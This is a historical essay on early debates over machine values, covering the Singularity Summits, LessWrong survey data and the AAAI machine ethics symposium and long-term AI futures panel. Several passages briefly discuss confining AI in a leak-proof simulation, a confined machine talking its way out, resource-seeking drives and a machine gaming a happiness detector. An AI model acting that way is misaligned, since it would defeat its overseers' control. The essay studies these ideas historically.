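Yudkowsky made a similar point against fixed values by asking what the ancient Greeks would have built into their machines. A machine that enforced Greek values would have prevented later generations from abolishing slavery and giving women rights. By the same reasoning, a machine that permanently enforced the values of California in 2007 might block improvements that nobody there could yet imagine. His 2004 proposal was meant to solve this problem by appealing to what people would wish for if they knew more. The Greek example is a strong objection to copying present values into a machine, but it leaves open how the machine would distinguish moral progress from mere change.

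Salamon opened the 2009 Summit by arguing that nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had started. Machines whose goals differed from ours might compete with us for resources, so work on building helpful goals into their basic design had to begin beforehand. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, also spoke that weekend and was much less worried, according to a Popular Science report in Ross's collection. He expected AI to come from searching the space of all possible programs. He saw no immediate danger, apparently because a program that exists to find new knowledge would gain nothing from killing people. Omohundro had argued in 2007 that self-improving machines would seek more resources whatever their purpose, which gives a reason to doubt Wolfram's view, since a search for knowledge could use a great many computers.

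Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, suggested evolving artificial minds inside a simulated world and choosing the cleverest. To keep them friendly to humans, the builders would have to make the simulation "leak-proof", controlling everything that went in and preventing the inhabitants from discovering their makers too early. Vinge had argued in 1993 that a confined machine would talk its way out. Chalmers's scheme is meant to avoid this by giving the machine nobody to talk to. But the builders presumably want results from it, and once they look at those results and respond, information flows both ways again.

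### The critics on the programme

The organisers invited people who disagreed with them. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, took part in 2006 from Maine, appearing life-size on a display. The Fight Aging! roundup includes only a hostile blogger's summary of his talk, "Being Good Enough". McKibben said that people should aim to live, not to live for ever, and that they were less happy than fifty years earlier. The blogger replied that this confused correlation with cause, and may have been right if McKibben was blaming technology for unhappiness. But to rebut the idea that more is always better, McKibben only had to show that people had not become happier after fifty years of having more.

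Another blogger complained that the loudest applause at Stanford went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views". Admission was free, so many in the audience may have been merely curious. In 2009, when a ticket cost $498, Myers reported "wild applause" for Kurzweil.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was a milder sceptic. According to *short attention span theater* (2006), he used cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's account, says his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, and finds little science in the ideas so far. Hofstadter also told the Stanford audience that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to look into the matter. Emerson quoted this call for scrutiny in the press release for the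 next Summit, where it reads like an endorsement.

The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008) lists Horgan's examples of fields where progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness. Horgan also accused believers of using rhetoric better suited to religion than to science. Kurzweil replied that only information technologies grow exponentially and that medicine was becoming one of them. Horgan's examples are good evidence against a general law of accelerating progress, but they did little to weaken the forecast about AI because none came from computing. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had made a related objection the year before, observing that world economic output and life expectancy had grown at a steady rate for a century.

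The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", spoke at the 2012 summit about the historical decline of violence and did not mention the Singularity. Kurzweil spoke next and, as Mic reported, used Pinker's figures as further support for his own trend.

McKibben wanted people to accept limits, while Hofstadter and Horgan doubted the forecasts. There is no record of any of them arguing at the Summits about which goals a machine should have or who should choose them. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had wanted someone to raise the question of who should choose. He complained that no speaker in 2006 would argue for government regulation of AI and asked why James Hughes was not on the programme. The organisers invited Hughes the following year, and he spoke on the politics of machine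 minds.

### Publicity and introductions

The Summits worked as publicity. Omohundro counted more than 40 media outlets in 2007, and MIRI boasts on its page of a front-page article in TIME. Some of the journalists stayed in touch. The science writer Carl Zimmer, who wrote in Scientific American that he attended in 2009 as one of "the curious skeptics", returned in 2012 to give a talk on viruses.

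Publicity didn't necessarily impress computer scientists. Myers asked Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, and who said no colleague had ever mentioned the Singularity. "We don't think about it," Rabkin said. Rabkin was only one student, and several leading AI researchers had by then spoken at a Summit, though mostly about their own work. Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, described his robot car in 2006 and said little about the Singularity.

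The talks were probably too short for research. Ari Schulman, who covered the 2009 Summit for The New Atlantis, found it conventional, with "dry talks, PowerPoint slides, and lectures in rapid succession". *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) quotes his impression that many attendees were most excited during the breaks, when they could crowd around the famous speakers. Some conversations off stage mattered a good deal. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, whose new company, DeepMind, soon had Thiel among its investors. Progress on Friendly AI was slower, and at the 2012 Summit Muehlhauser was still telling the audience that somebody needed to develop the mathematics for it.

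## Who read and wrote LessWrong?

Each Singularity Summit lasted a weekend, but the debate on LessWrong continued all year, and anyone with an internet connection could join. LessWrong is also the best documented of the early venues because its members liked surveys.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

In November 2006 Robin Hanson, the economist who had been a regular on the Extropians list, started Overcoming Bias, a blog about why people reason badly and how they might do better. For about two years Yudkowsky, the other main author, posted almost every day on probability, psychology, quantum physics, morality and AI. In early 2009 his essays became the first content of LessWrong, a new site where readers could publish their own posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The Brain Preservation Foundation, in *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, counts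 both men among the community's founders.

Many of LessWrong's first members had followed an older blog, Overcoming Bias. *Survey Results* (2009) reports that in May 2009, when LessWrong was about three months old, respondents to its first survey had spent an average of 13.6 months in the community around the two sites and had read, on average, about half of Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky and Hanson, who both wrote for that blog, had disagreed there at length about the Singularity. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion in a single machine, while Hanson expected the change to spread through the whole economy, with no one project far ahead. If Hanson was right, the goals of the first machine would matter much less. Of the 114 respondents with an opinion, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's.

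Members could vote any post or comment up or down, which affected what other readers noticed. Each author's running total of votes was called karma. Very few people had much karma. Of those who reported their karma in 2012, half had fewer than five points and a quarter had more than 136. About 107 had at least 1,000.

Karma measured other members' approval, so it may have rewarded agreement as well as quality. In 2009, people who had read more of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts tended to have more karma. Reading the posts may have made them better contributors, or taught them what other members liked to hear. People who spent more time on the site also had more karma, and they would have had more time to read the posts.

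The other source of unequal influence was the Sequences, the name members gave to Yudkowsky's essays once he had arranged them by theme. They were the forum's shared reading, and many members adopted their vocabulary. In 2012, about 43% of survey respondents had read at least three quarters of them, and 8% had never heard of them. Members later organised a group to reread them one post at a time.

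### Who answered the surveys

Scott Alexander, a member who then wrote as Yvain, ran the surveys of 2009, 2011 and 2012. Anyone who saw the announcement could take part. The percentages below are shares of all respondents, including those who skipped the question, so some differ from the figures Alexander published for 2009.

| | May 2009 | December 2011 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
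| Men | 96.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Women | 3.0% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| White | 89.2% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Libertarians | 37.3% | 32.3% | 30.3% |
| Consequentialists | 56.6% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

The 2012 figure for white respondents excludes Hispanic people, and Alexander dropped ten faulty or duplicate entries before calculating that year's percentages. Later surveys were larger still. Responses peaked at 3,083 in 2016, according to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*.

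The forum's politics had changed less than the published figures imply. Alexander reported that 45% were libertarians in 2009, but he counted only the 138 people whose political answers he could classify. If the share is calculated the same way throughout, it fell by seven percentage points in three and a half years. A member who analysed the 2011 data thought the longest-standing members were more libertarian because Overcoming Bias had been "a relatively libertarian blog". In 2012 liberals were the largest group, at 36%, and socialists made up 27.5%. LessWrong was thus less libertarian than the Extropians list, where 56% had called themselves libertarians or anarchists in 2002.

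In 2012 the United States supplied 54.9% of respondents, and Britain, Canada and Australia another 20%. About 40% were students. Their fields were as follows:

| Field, 2012 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Practical computing | 344 | 29.0% |
| Mathematics | 109 | 9.2% |
| Engineering | 98 | 8.3% |
| Academic computing | 72 | 6.1% |
| Finance and economics | 65 | 5.5% |
| AI | 39 | 3.3% |
| Philosophy | 36 | 3.0% |
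| Psychology | 25 | 2.1% |
| Other social science | 24 | 2.0% |
| Law | 21 | 1.8% |

The three computing groups add up to 38%, almost the same as the share of Summit appearances by people in AI and computing. But the Summit speakers included heads of laboratories, while most of the computing people on LessWrong were programmers or students. Although people on the forum debated how to give goals to an AI, only about one respondent in thirty worked on or studied AI.

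The surveys were incomplete. By one member's count in August 2012, 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments. Only about 600 of that year's respondents had ever commented, so more than half of those regular commenters had either left the site or ignored the survey. Alexander knew people who had organised their lives around the community and still didn't answer. One friend missed the announcement because she used the forum's chat channel and rarely looked at the main site. The surveys are good evidence about the young, male, mostly American crowd who spent thousands of hours reading and writing there, but small differences between years could easily be due to who happened to notice the link.

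### Moral views

LessWrong members differed from academic philosophers most clearly in their moral views. In November 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed 3,226 people, most of them professional philosophers or graduate students. For comparison, LessWrong members used the results from 931 of these people, mainly academic philosophers. Of the 931, 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results, drew 25.9%, and virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, drew 18.2%. The remaining 32.3% gave some other answer.

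In 2012, 62% of LessWrong users were consequentialists, 14% were virtue ethicists and 4.2% were deontologists. Among philosophers, deontology was the most popular of the three theories.

The two surveys asked different questions, however. PhilPapers asked philosophers which theory they accepted or leaned towards, and let them say that they were undecided, rejected the choice or preferred a mixture. Alexander asked members which moral philosophy they "MOST identify" with, which is much easier to answer because people can identify with a theory without having examined the objections to it. Several respondents in 2009 complained that they knew they were consequentialists but didn't know what either Yudkowsky's kind of consequentialism or the ordinary kind was.

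The gap is too large for the difference in wording to explain, though its exact size means little. Among those who picked one of the three theories, 35% of the philosophers and 77% of the LessWrong respondents were consequentialists. Even counting every philosopher who gave some other answer as a consequentialist would bring the philosophers' share to only 56%, below LessWrong's 62%.

It is harder to say where the consequentialism came from. Programmers may like theories that involve calculation, and nobody surveyed a comparable group of programmers who had never read Yudkowsky. The table above, which counts everyone, shows no fall in the consequentialist share between 2009 and 2011. The published share did fall, from 73.4% to about 62%, but this may not reflect newcomers with other views. The 2009 figure leaves out everyone who skipped the question, and Alexander did not offer virtue ethics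 as an option that year, though five people wrote it in.

### Readers and writers

In the 2012 survey, 46% of respondents had never written anything on the site, and another 30% had written only comments. Only 102 people, or 8.6%, had published in Main, the section for more substantial articles. So the survey averages mostly describe the audience, and we need to know whether the writers were different.

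The best evidence on this is an analysis that a member posted under *2011 Survey Results*. It combines 822 respondents' karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community into one measure of how strongly each was tied to LessWrong. The strength of these ties had no detectable relation to gender or age. People with stronger ties were more likely to be consequentialists and expected the Singularity sooner. They also thought a global catastrophe more probable and were more likely to name unfriendly AI as its cause. The member counted only differences that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but did not give their sizes.

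The 2012 data show the same pattern. Alexander had included a question that Yudkowsky had posed on Overcoming Bias: is it worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture, or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye? Someone who adds up harms has to prefer the torture, because enough specks will outweigh anything. Among all respondents, 22% chose torture and 37% chose the specks. Among the 107 or so with at least 1,000 karma, 42% chose torture and 29% chose the specks. Many people skipped the question, and frequent writers may have skipped it less, but that can't explain why the order reversed. The people whose posts other members most approved of were more willing to accept the unpleasant result of adding up harms, and an agent whose utility function added them up in the same way would also choose the torture.

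These results may mean that the Sequences persuaded people, or that people who disagreed with them received fewer votes and gradually left. Surveys that followed the same people over several years could distinguish between these explanations, but each of Alexander's surveys covered only a single point in time.

Nobody seems to have published the occupations of the frequent writers. The member who analysed the 2011 data skipped the background questions with many categories. We therefore don't know whether philosophers or AI researchers wrote more than their share of the posts. This is a serious gap, because the writers' fields are what we most want to know.

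### Was it a forum about AI?

In 2012, Alexander asked for short descriptions of LessWrong, and one respondent wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter." The Harry Potter part had some truth to it. Yudkowsky had been publishing a long piece of fan fiction in which Harry is a rationalist, and 22% of respondents had found the forum through it, about as many as had been there since Overcoming Bias.

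Alexander's survey results don't suggest that the typical LessWrong member was obsessed with AI. He asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5%. Unfriendly AI was third with 13.5%, just ahead of nuclear war with 13.1%. In 2011, unfriendly AI had been second with 16.5%.

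They are an imperfect test, though. Someone could think a pandemic more likely and still worry more about AI, because a pandemic might leave survivors who could rebuild. Alexander's deadline also affects the answers about unfriendly AI, because the median respondent in 2011 expected the Singularity in 2080, only twenty years before it. And 13.5% still came to 160 people, about four times as many as worked on AI or studied it.

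The most prolific writers answered differently. A member went by hand through the 2012 respondents with at least 4,000 karma and found 24 answers to the question about disasters. Ten named unfriendly AI and seven named an engineered pandemic. If this group had answered like the rest of the forum, about three would have named AI. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large and agrees with the 2011 analysis.

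Donations were concentrated too. In 2012, 961 people reported how much they gave each year to the Singularity Institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality, a new non-profit that had grown out of the Institute and taught reasoning skills. At least three quarters of them gave nothing, but the average was still $309, or about $297,000 in total. The same people gave an average of $13 to research on ageing.

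So the reputation for obsession fits the people who wrote and paid the most much better than it fits the readers. Another respondent described the site as "Social skills philosophy and AI theorists on the same site, not noticing each other."

### Why so few women?

Members noticed early on that almost all of them were men. Yudkowsky discussed the problem in *Of Gender and Rationality*, which he posted in April 2009, before the first survey had confirmed it. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Of Gender and Rationality*, a notice from the later group rereading, the post gives nine possible causes, each with a possible remedy. Two concerned the amount of argument. Perhaps the men argued more than was reasonable and drove sensible women away, or perhaps they argued the right amount, or even too little, and women new to the forum still found it unpleasant. For the second case, Yudkowsky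 proposed asking women who had recently joined what put them off, then fixing whatever was unreasonable and trying to soften the rest. Women had left the Extropians list with much the same complaint, if Hughes's report is right.

In *my way* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that he could not imagine the teacher of rationality in his stories as a woman, and that he had realised how much of his approach to the subject was "specifically male". Because his Sequences were the forum's common reading, newcomers had to get used to a style that one man had developed to suit himself. This does not mean that the arguments in the Sequences were wrong.

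Other members blamed the forum's origins. Hanson often wrote about gender politics on Overcoming Bias, and one commenter pointed out that everyone who had come from there must have agreed with those posts, put up with them or ignored them. Another said that LessWrong recruited from computing, economics, atheism and libertarianism, which were already mostly male. A commenter in *seq rerun of gender and rationality* thought that some of the examples in posts were part of the problem because they treated men as fellow thinkers and women as objects of desire. In July 2009 a single post on the subject drew about 500 comments.

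Women were at most slightly scarcer among LessWrong's writers than among its silent readers. About eight of the 107 respondents with 1,000 karma were women, compared with the eleven that women's overall share of the forum would predict, and the 2011 analysis found no link between gender and strength of ties. In academic philosophy, by contrast, the essay *Women Don't Blog* reports that women were only half as likely to blog as their male colleagues. It argues that staying out was a rational choice because blogging was riskier for women and less likely to help them. Women on LessWrong may also have had good reasons not to write, but most of the shortage must have arisen earlier, among people who could not be surveyed because they never found the site or looked at it once and left.

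How people found LessWrong made some difference to its share of women. Among the 2011 respondents, 33% of the women had come through the Harry Potter story, compared with 17% of the men, and 18% of the women had come through a friend, compared with 10% of the men. The men were more likely to have come from Overcoming Bias or another blog. One member reported that a recent meetup in Ohio had been 31% female, and that a partner or a date had introduced every one of the women. The Harry Potter story explains only part of the rise in women's share since 2009, because women made up about 7% of the 2011 respondents who had not come through it. As with the transhumanists, the predominance of men in computing can't explain the whole gender gap.

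The shortage of women probably affected the forum's average opinions. In 2011 the men gave a 24.7% chance that someone alive at the time would reach the age of 1,000, and the women gave 9.2%. The gap was similar the next year, and women were also more sceptical of several other futurist ideas. These women had chosen to join, so those who stayed away may have been even more sceptical. Alexander did not report whether men and women differed about unfriendly AI.

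### Other missing people

A commenter on the 2009 survey worried about the number of engineers and programmers. The commenter argued that such people spend their days with systems somebody designed, where a little evidence is often enough to work out the plan. If they take that habit into subjects where there is no plan, they may be confident and badly wrong. When another member doubted that clever people go astray outside their own fields, the commenter cited Linus Pauling's belief in vitamin C as a cure for cancer, but admitted to having only a couple of cases and some anecdotes. The worry is plausible but unproven. If it is right, machine values are a likely subject for this mistake, because nobody designed human values and an engineer might be too ready to accept a short formula for them.

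A later thread took up race and nationality. One member pointed out that 28.3% of the American students who got the top mark in an advanced physics exam in 2008 were Asian, compared with only 3.8% of the 2009 survey respondents who gave their race. A member who was not a native English speaker had found the language a barrier and wanted to translate the Sequences, starting with Japanese and Chinese. The same member saw no need to apologise for the forum's makeup, arguing that good reasoning works equally well for everybody. The person who started the thread felt strongly that a lack of diversity made a group worse at its job, but conceded that the feeling was stronger than the evidence for it.

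In one reply, a member recalled describing Friendly AI to a Black acquaintance, whose main concern was that the machine would be sentient and yet owned and controlled. The member took this as a sign that culture affects which worry comes to mind first. This was only one conversation, and many members of the largely male World Transhumanist Association had also thought of machines as possible persons.

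## What did academic philosophers and AI researchers discuss in their own meetings?

Few people on LessWrong studied ethics or AI for a living. Philosophers and AI researchers held their own meetings, two of which bear directly on machine values. In November 2005, computer scientists and philosophers met in Arlington, Virginia, for a symposium on machine ethics, where they wanted to know how to make a machine behave well. In February 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers spent a weekend at Asilomar, California, discussing the long-term effects of their work. They also had to decide whether the public was right to be worried. AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, sponsored both meetings.

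### How machine ethics began

In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), James Gips, who taught computer science at Boston College, asked how robots should behave once they could move about freely. He started from Asimov's three laws. For about ten years, hardly anyone built on work of this kind.

That began to change in 2002, when Iva Smit chaired a workshop on ethical decision-making in humans and machines at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany. Several people who attended the workshops there later founded machine ethics. Nick Bostrom also took part, and his 2003 paper with the paperclip example appeared in the proceedings, so at least some machine ethicists could have read it early. But no title on the 2005 programme mentions superintelligence or the Singularity.

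AAAI lists the organisers of the 2005 symposium as Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford; Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut; and Chris Armen, another computer scientist. The Andersons hoped the work would improve ethics as well as machines. A programmer has to make an ethical theory exact enough to compute, which exposes gaps that a philosopher can leave in it.

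James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished between implicit and explicit ethical agents, and the field adopted his distinction. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers built it that way, like a cash machine that always pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from ethical principles and can cite a principle to justify its choice. The Andersons wanted explicit agents because nobody can foresee every situation a machine will face, and a machine with principles can apply them in situations its other instructions don't cover.

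The contents list from AAAI (2005) has 19 papers but no authors' names. Later citations and surviving copies name the 19 people who wrote 14 of the papers. Seven worked mainly in philosophy and seven in computing. The other five include Christopher Cloos, who gave only a home address in California, and Laura Pană of the Politehnica University of Bucharest, whose department is unclear. One or two people could reasonably be classified differently. Selmer Bringsjord, for example, is counted under computing here but was also a philosopher. By this count, philosophers made up more than a third of the known authors, whereas they were rare at the Singularity Summits.

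### Rules, cases and mixtures of the two

Roughly eight of the 19 papers were about how to build an ethical machine. Most of the others were about whether a machine could be a moral agent, or what its moral or legal status would be. Steve Torrance, for instance, argued that only living organisms can truly feel, and that a full moral agent must be able to feel.

The builders disagreed about whether to start from rules or from examples. Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Paul Bello preferred rules written in deontic logic, a formal language for stating what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A computer could then prove that a robot would take only permitted actions and carry out every obligatory one. They left the choice of rules to others. Such a proof covers only the world as the robot's program represents it, so a robot proven to obey a rule against running people over could still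 run over someone it had mistaken for a shadow.

Thomas Powers considered a machine that follows Kant's ethics. It would take a proposed rule of action, suppose that everybody followed it, and reject the rule if the result contradicted rules it had already accepted. The problem is that if two rules contradict each other, the machine keeps whichever it happened to consider first.

Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on examples of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network gave plausible answers about new cases but no reasons for them, and Guarini concluded that a moral agent needs principles to revise its views. Bruce McLaren's programs helped people reason from precedents. One found past cases and sections of professional codes relevant to an engineer's problem, though it did this less well than an ethics review board. McLaren deliberately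 left the decision to the engineer.

In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) proposed a program that would learn from a much larger set of examples, the whole web. It would search for descriptions of an action and count the approving and disapproving words nearby. Both worked in information science at Hokkaido University in Japan. They trusted ordinary people more than ethicists, since most people behave decently without having studied ethics. But people may want a household robot to behave better than the average person, and what people write online is a poor guide to what they do.

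Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Smit compared the two approaches, calling them "top-down" and "bottom-up". A strict reading of utilitarianism seems to require calculating all the consequences of every action for everyone affected, which nobody can do, while a machine that has only learned from experience may have learned the wrong thing. Wallach and Allen argued in *Moral Machines* (2009) that builders would probably need both approaches. Allen was a philosopher of mind who had worked on animal cognition and taken graduate courses in AI. He did not consider himself an ethicist, and first came to the subject by asking whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory recommends.

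Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality*, on computer models of moral reasoning, in 1992, but Oxford University Press later advertised *Moral Machines* as the first book on building artificial moral agents. The field was still small. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, *Moral Machines* cited some 450 sources, but only about 100 dealt with the field's main questions.

In *Moral Intelligence for Human and Artificial Agents*, Pană rejected the assumption, shared by most of the builders, that machines should have a human morality. Pană thought human morality was too vague and inconsistent to program, and wanted people to invent a new one that they and machines could both follow. Pană also held that artificial moral agents had to be free, and perhaps even unpredictable, whereas Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello were trying to prove that their robots would not be free or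 unpredictable.

### A patient refuses treatment

The Andersons and Armen turned one of the mixtures into a working program, which they described in 2006. It dealt with a single dilemma: if a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker recommends, should the health worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

Three duties apply: to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Medical ethicists had a well-known list of such duties but no general rule for deciding which takes priority. The Andersons and Armen had a program learn such a rule from cases. For each possible action, every duty gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). The program then subtracts one action's scores from the other's.

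The program arrived at this rule: try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and things like severe pain or irrational fear. The scores below are invented to illustrate the method. Each is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting the refusal.

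| The refusal | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From irrational fear, with slight harm | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 | Try again |
| Fully autonomous, with severe harm | −1 − 2 = −3 | 2 − (−2) = 4 | 0 | Accept |
| From irrational fear, losing a moderate benefit | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | Accept |
| From irrational fear, losing a large benefit | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | 2 − (−2) = 4 | Try again |

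A utility function that multiplies each duty's score by a fixed positive weight and adds up the results couldn't produce these answers. Let *a* be the weight for autonomy and *h* the weight for avoiding harm. To recommend trying again with the first patient, the function would need 2*h* to be greater than 2*a*, so *h* must be greater than *a*. To accept the second patient's refusal, it would need 4*h* to be less than 3*a*, so *h* must be less than three quarters of *a*. Both can't be true if the weights are positive. Under the learned rule, a fully autonomous refusal is final, however severe the harm.

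There were only 18 possible cases. The program received four of them with the right answers, and the same four with the answers reversed as examples of wrong answers. It started with the hypothesis that every action is better than every other, then added conditions until the hypothesis fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The finished rule gave the expected answer in the remaining 14 cases.

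The Andersons thought the program had discovered a new rule, since as far as they knew nobody had stated it before. But this was an easy test of machine ethics. The answers to all 18 cases came from one published discussion of similar cases, and the Andersons assumed that medical ethicists agreed with it. They had chosen medicine partly because its ethicists agree more than those in other fields. A program that has to learn from agreed answers is of little help where people disagree, as they do about much of what a very capable machine might do.

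The Andersons also gave the rule to EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur. The harm score rises as the hours pass, until the rule favours a reminder and, if the patient ignores it, a message to the doctor. Unlike the earlier program, which only gave advice, EthEl acted by itself.

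### The paper on superintelligent machines

Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who later criticised the first Singularity Summit, also submitted a paper to the 2005 symposium. The organisers rejected it but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that societies have moved towards equal rights partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. He thought machines far more intelligent than people would end that equality and let whoever controlled them rule everyone else. People can choose their machines' motives, though not their own evolved ones, and Hibbard wanted the law to require machines that value the long-term happiness of all humans and give priority to the least happy. He also expected machines to take every job eventually, and repeated the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion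 that governments gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

Hibbard saw that a machine like this might kill people it could not make happy. His solution was to keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible happiness. But people also die of other causes, and after the first death, the least happy person would be someone beyond help. A machine that considered only the worst-off would then have no reason to help the living. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with people who are alive but inconsolable, and wrote that it "should be avoided" without explaining how.

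Yudkowsky had a different objection. In an earlier version of the proposal, quoted in his *Magical Categories*, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and builders would then make happiness the basic goal of more capable machines. Yudkowsky thought a very capable machine might satisfy that goal by filling the world with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard's 2005 paper calls a similar objection about smiling dolls absurd, because a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at telling a doll from a person. But a machine that can tell the difference may still pursue dolls if its goal is whatever triggers the detector it learned from.

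One of the symposium's reviewers found many statements in Hibbard's paper false or questionable. The reviewer also doubted that politics must ultimately settle machine values, since few ethicists would settle a moral dispute by vote. Hibbard replied that societies do settle important moral questions politically, and that ethicists' job is to inform the decision. They disagreed about who should choose a machine's values. The Andersons took their correct answers from ethicists, while Hibbard wanted the public to decide.

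Hibbard wrote in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, a complaint about the proceedings, that every paper on implementation except Guarini's used logic. This is wrong. Rzepka and Araki used statistics. The Andersons and Armen presented an arithmetic method for following utilitarianism, which multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then adds up the results. McLaren compared cases instead of using deduction.

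The clearest counterexample is *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), a plan for a household robot that would look after a person's health. The robot would read the person's vital signs from wearable sensors and estimate the probability of conditions such as a stroke. It would score states of health from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs, with a high fever at perhaps −800, and choose the course of action with the highest expected total. It would mop the floor when nobody was likely to walk through and slip.

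Cloos wanted the robot to give aspirin to anyone who seemed to be having a stroke, which would have been unsafe however carefully the robot calculated. Aspirin can help if the cause is a clot, but some strokes are bleeds, which aspirin can make worse, so doctors wait for a scan before giving it.

Hibbard was closer to the truth about reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. He considered it the essence of intelligence, and thought that a machine's experience would probably override any ethics its builders had written in logic. None of the implementations he could have read was built around reinforcement learning, though one paper, by Cloos, came close to what he wanted. Cloos used a reward function and the mathematical framework that reinforcement learning also uses, but the robot would mainly calculate its plan from a model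 of the world supplied by its designers. Cloos left a fuller learning system to future research.

Hibbard also complained that the symposium had neglected practical problems such as mass unemployment. He seems to have been right, since none of the 19 titles mentions work, inequality or government. In the organisers' defence, they had defined their subject as the behaviour of machines towards people and other machines, which leaves out unemployment caused by machines that behave well.

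Hibbard found a more interested audience among the futurists. In 2012 Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, published a conversation with him, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard was still worried about whom the machines would serve. The discussion refers to a "1% machine", one that would work for the most powerful 1% of humanity.

### The panel on long-term AI futures

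In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and AAAI's president at the time, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AI researchers eventually had to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He thought technologists were offering something like the religious idea of the Rapture. The futurists had helped to put the subject on the agenda, though nobody from the Singularity Institute was on the panel.

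AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the chairs. All were AI or computing researchers. The nearest to an exception was Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who had also taught philosophy. Another member, Sebastian Thrun, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from machine ethics had attended, even though AAAI had held the machine ethics symposium less than four years earlier.

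Seven of the panel's 25 members (28%) were women, close to women's share of AI authors and four times their share at the Singularity Summits of 2006 to 2011. One woman more or fewer would change the figure by four percentage points. Still, the panel's members were well-known and mostly senior researchers, so seniority probably explains little of the shortage of women at the Summits.

The members talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genetic material, after halting some of their own experiments. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) acknowledged the parallel but wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They saw nothing like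 the urgency of 1975, and AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

David McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But panel members also wanted more research on verification, which means checking the range of things a complex system might do, to avoid surprises.

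Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and its possible forms, followed by technical work on how likely each form was. This is somewhat at odds with the plan to reassure the public. It is reasonable to doubt a vague prediction, but it is hard to explain why an event is improbable before deciding what the event would be.

A second subgroup, under Milind Tambe, dealt with nearer-term problems. It wanted AI that protects privacy, and systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties to the people working with them. It also discussed malicious use, such as a future computer virus that might gather information about its victims for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack but wanted defensive research to start before there was one. The Friendly AI writers made the same kind of argument about superintelligence.

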